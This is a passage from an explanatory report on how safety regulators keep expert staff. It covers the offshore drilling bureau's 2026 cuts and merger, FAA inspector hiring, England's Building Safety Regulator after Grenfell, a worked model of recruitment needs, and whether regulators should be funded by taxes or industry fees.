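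Frank Rusco, a director at the Government Accountability Office (GAO), said the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE) had made offshore drilling much safer, and he credited its regional staff more than its leaders. The leaders had begun several projects to improve management since 2013 but completed none, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *GAO report finds BSEE leaders relied more on consultants than staff*. Enforcement also remained weak in some areas. For example, GAO found in 2024 that companies had missed the deadline for dismantling more than 75 percent of their idle or end-of-lease wells and platforms in the Gulf (Oil & Gas Journal, *GAO*, 2024).

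#### Cuts and a merger in 2026

Some of this capacity has since been lost. *Shrunken offshore energy regulator faces an outsize challenge* (Northey and Stevenson, 2026) reports that the leasing and safety bureaus together once had 1,500 full-time staff under President Biden, but about 1,000 by April 2026. The Trump administration proposed cutting staff further to 874 and funding by 42 percent for fiscal year 2027. These staff totals include leasing and office workers, so they do not show how many inspectors left. But the bureau's top safety official in Alaska wrote in a public comment that cuts had left the office "below sustainable levels". The administration put the official on leave after the comment made news.

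On July 10, 2026, the Interior Secretary merged the two bureaus into a Marine Minerals Administration. The Department of the Interior's *Establishment of the Marine Minerals Administration* argues that having two bureaus duplicated management, and that companies' operational failures, not the structure of the old agency, caused the 2010 disaster. A separate office will still collect the government's oil revenue. The order also directs the new agency to expand its inspection programme. The secretary told Congress in May that he wanted "more inspectors", according to *Dems request probe of offshore agency reorganization* (2026), from Rep. Jared Huffman's office.

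Critics fear that leasing will again take priority over safety, as the 2011 commission said it had at the old agency. Walter Cruickshank, who worked for offshore regulators for more than 40 years, told Northey and Stevenson that a combined agency can keep safety prominent if its managers want to. He said a separate bureau had made this easier because a safety official automatically attended regular meetings with the department's political leaders.

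### The FAA after 2020

Congress funded more certification staff in the 2020 law that followed the 737 MAX crashes. The FAA says it has since added certification engineers, and specialists in industrial and systems engineering who help it oversee companies with delegated authority. These specialists could help the FAA analyse how changes interact across a whole aircraft, an analysis that the MAX's certification did not require.

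But the agency has recently been losing people faster than it hires them. The table combines figures from the FAA's *Aviation Safety Oversight and Certification Workforce Plan* with the engineer departures in AVweb's *FAA Calls For More Safety Inspectors, Engineers*. The last column is the FAA's forecast average for the next ten years.

| | Hired in 2025 | Left in 2025 | Planned hires in 2026 | Expected yearly departures |
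|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety inspectors | 338 | 424 | 351 | 292 |
| Safety engineers | 60 | 91 | 90 | 66 |

Even if the FAA met its hiring target and only 292 inspectors left in fiscal year 2026, it would gain 59 inspectors, fewer than the 86 it lost the year before. The plan also cuts the number of non-supervisory inspectors for manufacturers of large aircraft from 57 to 53. That is surprising after the door plug accident, and it will make it harder for the FAA to keep its July promise to spend more time on Boeing's factory floor.

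The FAA tries to shorten training by hiring people who already know the industry. Its aviation safety staff are 46 years old on average when they join, and initial technical courses last one to 15 weeks. It offers some inspectors $25,000 to work for three years in places where it has trouble recruiting. The FAA's plan lists no similar bonus for engineers.

#### Working out how many people are enough

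The FAA has struggled to measure its shortage of inspectors for at least two decades. Safety+Health's *FAA should improve safety inspector staffing methods, OIG says* reports that a 2006 National Research Council study found the agency's methods for staffing inspectors ineffective, and that auditors found the model the agency introduced in 2009 used incomplete and outdated data.

The FAA's current staffing model multiplies the average hours each activity has required by the number of activities expected in each future year. This can build an existing shortage into the forecast. Suppose an office should review 100 test plans a year but has only enough staff for 60. If each review takes ten hours, its records will show 600 hours of work instead of 1,000, and a forecast based on those records will include no extra staff. The FAA says it examines how shortages affect its activities and lets experts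 adjust the results, which may correct some of this error.

GAO found that the FAA's safety office also does not regularly reassess the critical skills of its inspectors and engineers after hiring them, according to FLYING's *GAO Questions the FAA Office of Aviation Safety's Workforce Oversight*. So the agency could fill every post and still lack people who understand a new kind of flight-control software.

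### Building control in England

In June 2017 a fire at Grenfell Tower, a block of flats in London, killed 72 people. It spread through combustible cladding that contractors had added during a refurbishment. Since the 1980s, English developers had been able to choose whether to pay the local council or a private firm to inspect their work. The public inquiry said in its final report in 2024 that this created a conflict of interest, because inspectors had a commercial reason to please developers.

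However, public employment did not guarantee competent inspection at Grenfell. The local council's own inspectors oversaw the refurbishment, and the inquiry found that they had failed to check it properly. The inquiry also recommended a single regulator for the whole construction industry.

The government had already created the Building Safety Regulator in 2021, inside the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety agency. Developers can no longer choose their inspector for residential buildings over 18 metres or seven storeys. The regulator must approve the design before construction starts (gateway 2) and the finished building before people move in (gateway 3), according to International Fire and Safety Journal's *Building Safety Regulator becomes standalone body in Gateway 2 reform milestone*.

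From October 2023 to March 2025, applications arrived faster than the regulator could decide them. The law firm Pinsent Masons blamed a shortage of resources and uncertainty about what applicants had to prove. Hiring more staff would have addressed only the shortage, because an inspector cannot quickly approve an application that is missing necessary evidence.

#### The reforms of 2025

In mid-2025 the government appointed two former leaders of the London Fire Brigade to run the Building Safety Regulator. It also introduced a faster process that brought building inspectors and engineers directly into the organisation, according to the law firm Charles Russell Speechlys. A new "innovation unit" began handling applications for new buildings in August. The regulator made more than 700 decisions in the last quarter of 2025, up from just over 200 in the first, according to Inside Housing's *Building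 Safety Regulator triples rate of Gateway 2 decisions* (2026). In January 2026 it left the Health and Safety Executive and became a separate public body.

Better leadership, clearer guidance and in-house experts all arrived at about the same time, so the increase does not show which helped most. Figures from the Building Safety Regulator (2026) on applications for new buildings also show that clearing old cases did not shorten the queue:

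| Undecided applications | October 1, 2025 | February 25, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Older cases under the previous process | 91 | 3 |
| Cases in the innovation unit | 27 | 123 |
| Older cases from the change of regime | 34 | 29 |
| Total | 152 | 155 |

Most cases in the queue were newer, which is an improvement. In 2026 the regulator's chairman said that approvals typically took 13 to 15 weeks, against a target of 12. Repairs to existing buildings took longer, averaging around 34 weeks, and about 280 repair schemes were waiting, according to Urban Living News' *Gateway 2 approvals move closer to 12-week target, says BSR*.

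The Building Safety Regulator's *Building control approval application data* (2026) shows that the regulator was approving 85 percent of applications for these repairs by the end of June. The regulator attributed the rise partly to better guidance and more contact with applicants. Staff may also have become less strict, and only an independent check of approved designs could rule that out.

### What keeps expertise in an agency

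Pay matters, but a regulator may not have to fully match industry salaries. Many offshore oil jobs require up to two weeks at sea at a time, while the government's inspectors and engineers rarely spend more than five nights away. One manager told GAO that some recruits had left industry to be with their families. Agencies can also offer better chances of promotion. Some of the government's offshore staff told GAO that they had few, and FAA engineers in the 1980s had to leave certification work to advance.

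New inspectors also need supervised practice, which takes time from experienced ones. In 2010, engineers in the Gulf of Mexico office were working extra hours to keep up and could not attend training. An agency that waits to hire until it is badly short of staff may therefore have too few people to teach the recruits.

Keeping some of the work in-house gives staff that practice. England's regulator brought inspectors and engineers into the organisation, where they could also learn from one application to the next. The offshore bureau's leaders, by contrast, hired a consultant to develop performance measures. This was the first of three attempts, all of which failed to produce a working system.

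Even skilled inspectors need access to firms' data. The 2026 audit of the FAA's oversight of United Airlines listed both staff shortages and obstacles to obtaining the airline's data, according to JDA Aviation Technology Solutions' *DOT IG points out that 2 FAA MX inspectors not keeping up*. Hiring more inspectors would not fix the data problem unless the agency could also demand the records.

Agencies sometimes try to stop firms from hiring away inspectors the agencies have trained. The Bureau of Land Management, which inspects oil wells on federal land, makes inspectors repay the cost of their training, about $48,000, if they leave within two years of certification. This keeps trained people for a while but does not stop an inspector from going easy on a possible future employer. Making inspectors wait before joining a company they have overseen would reduce that risk, though it would also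 make the government job less attractive. An agency that hires people mid-career also needs a rule barring them from inspecting their former employers.

### How many people must an agency hire?

Suppose an agency has 700 fully trained inspectors and needs 1,000. Each year it loses a tenth of its trained inspectors and a tenth of its trainees, roughly the rate at the offshore bureau in 2012. Recruits join at the start of the year and need three years of training before they can inspect alone. The agency wants to have all 1,000 inspectors by the end of the fifth year.

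Dividing 300 by five suggests 60 recruits a year, but that ignores departures. Only 413 of the original 700 will still be there after five years (700 × 0.9⁵), so recruits must fill the other 587 places. Only those who join in the first three years can finish training in time, and some of them will leave too:

587 = yearly hires × (0.9⁵ + 0.9⁴ + 0.9³) = yearly hires × 1.976

The agency must therefore hire about 297 people a year for three years, nearly five times the simple estimate. After that, hiring 137 a year would keep it fully staffed. The table compares this plan with hiring 159 people a year for all five years, which would fill 1,000 posts on time if the agency counted trainees as inspectors.

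| End of year | Trained, with 159 hires a year | Trained, with 297 hires a year for three years, then 137 | Trainees under the larger plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 630 | 630 | 267 |
| 2 | 567 | 567 | 508 |
| 3 | 626 | 727 | 508 |
| 4 | 680 | 871 | 364 |
| 5 | 728 | 1,000 | 234 |

With 159 hires a year, the agency would report every post filled but still be 272 trained inspectors short. Under both plans, the shortage would get worse for two years before it improved. The larger plan would also leave 567 inspectors to do all the work and supervise 508 trainees, which may be more than they can manage.

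Hiring experienced people greatly reduces the number of recruits needed. If recruits needed only one year of training, 159 a year would be enough to close the real gap. Keeping staff helps too. If training took three years but only 6 percent of staff left each year, the agency would need 207 recruits a year instead of 297.

GAO's estimate suggests that cutting departures from 10 to 6 percent through pay alone would take a raise of about $27,000 per person, or $27 million a year for 1,000 inspectors. The estimate may not hold for such a large raise, and higher pay will not prevent every retirement. Hiring 90 fewer people a year would save only about $4 million in training at the Bureau of Land Management's costs, plus some trainees' salaries, so the case for higher pay depends mostly on how much better experienced inspectors are than new ones.

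The number of recruits needed also depends on the agency's size. An agency that needed 3,000 inspectors and had the same shortage of 300 would need about 710 recruits a year, because it would have many more departures to replace.

### Taxes or industry fees

A long rebuilding programme needs steady funding, since a hiring freeze in the third year would undo much of the work. Regulators can get this funding from the legislature or from the firms they oversee, and each source threatens their independence in a different way.

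| | Money from the legislature | Compulsory fees set by law | Fees to an inspector the firm chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| When work increases | The regulator must ask for more | Income can rise with the work | Income rises with the number of clients |
| When the industry shrinks | The budget can stay the same | Income falls | Income falls |
| Main risk to independence | Politicians can cut the budget to weaken enforcement | Firms may demand influence in return, and the regulator may protect an industry that funds it | The inspector may approve bad work to keep a client |

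Compulsory fees avoid the conflict of interest in Gujarat's old audit system, but fee income may not match the inspection workload. The offshore bureau inspected 1,700 to 1,800 facilities a year around 2021, and the government counted nearly 1,300 offshore structures at the end of 2025. The two counts may not cover exactly the same things, but a flat fee per facility would have brought in much less money, even if the remaining deepwater platforms took longer to inspect.

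Fees also do not protect a regulator from political decisions about its size. Banks fund the FDIC and the OCC, yet both agencies cut staff in 2025 and 2026. Fees would protect a regulator more if the law let it spend the income without yearly approval, but the legislature would then lose one way to control a wasteful or overly strict agency.

### Objections to rebuilding

Cost is a serious objection to raising inspectors' pay at some agencies but not at others. In 2019 the offshore bureau spent about $14 million on inspectors' labour and $34 million on helicopters and other transport. A 35 percent raise for every inspector would have added about $5 million to its budget of roughly $200 million. But pay and benefits make up 83 percent of spending at the FAA's safety organisation, so a similar raise there would be much harder to afford.

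Closer checks can also slow approvals, and delays can be dangerous. When English repair schemes wait 34 weeks for approval, residents may spend that time in buildings with known fire risks. Kennedys' *Gateway 3 delays leave thousands of new homes empty* found 44 finished projects that had waited more than three months for final approval, although the legal limit is normally eight weeks. The regulator replied that these were older projects with "significant safety issues", which would mean that some of the delay was the system working as intended.

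Higher pay is less effective when experts are scarce, because a regulator that raises pay may only take people from another regulator. The Bureau of Land Management could pay its natural resource specialists up to 35 percent extra, while the offshore leasing bureau in the same department did not know it could request the same for its specialists. Borrowing staff works faster, as when bank examiners went to the ninth district in 1986, but only if other offices have trained people to spare. Offshore officials told GAO that they could not keep relying on borrowed staff and overtime.

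These difficulties strengthen the case for better-designed delegation, in which firms or outside auditors would do routine checks and a small government staff would test their work. In the Gujarat experiment, extra government inspections alone did little. Offshore operators already have to hire accredited auditors to review their safety management every three years. But API's Center for Offshore Safety accredits those auditors, so the trade association whose role the 2011 commission criticised still helps decide who may check its members. The government could accredit the auditors itself, assign them at random and repeat a sample of their checks.

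Such a system would need fewer public inspectors than yearly visits to every platform. The National Academies found that yearly visits made speed a priority, so making fewer visits could also allow inspectors to look more closely. But judging an audit of a company's safety management takes more skill than checking valves against a list, so the government's experts would still need to do some full inspections.
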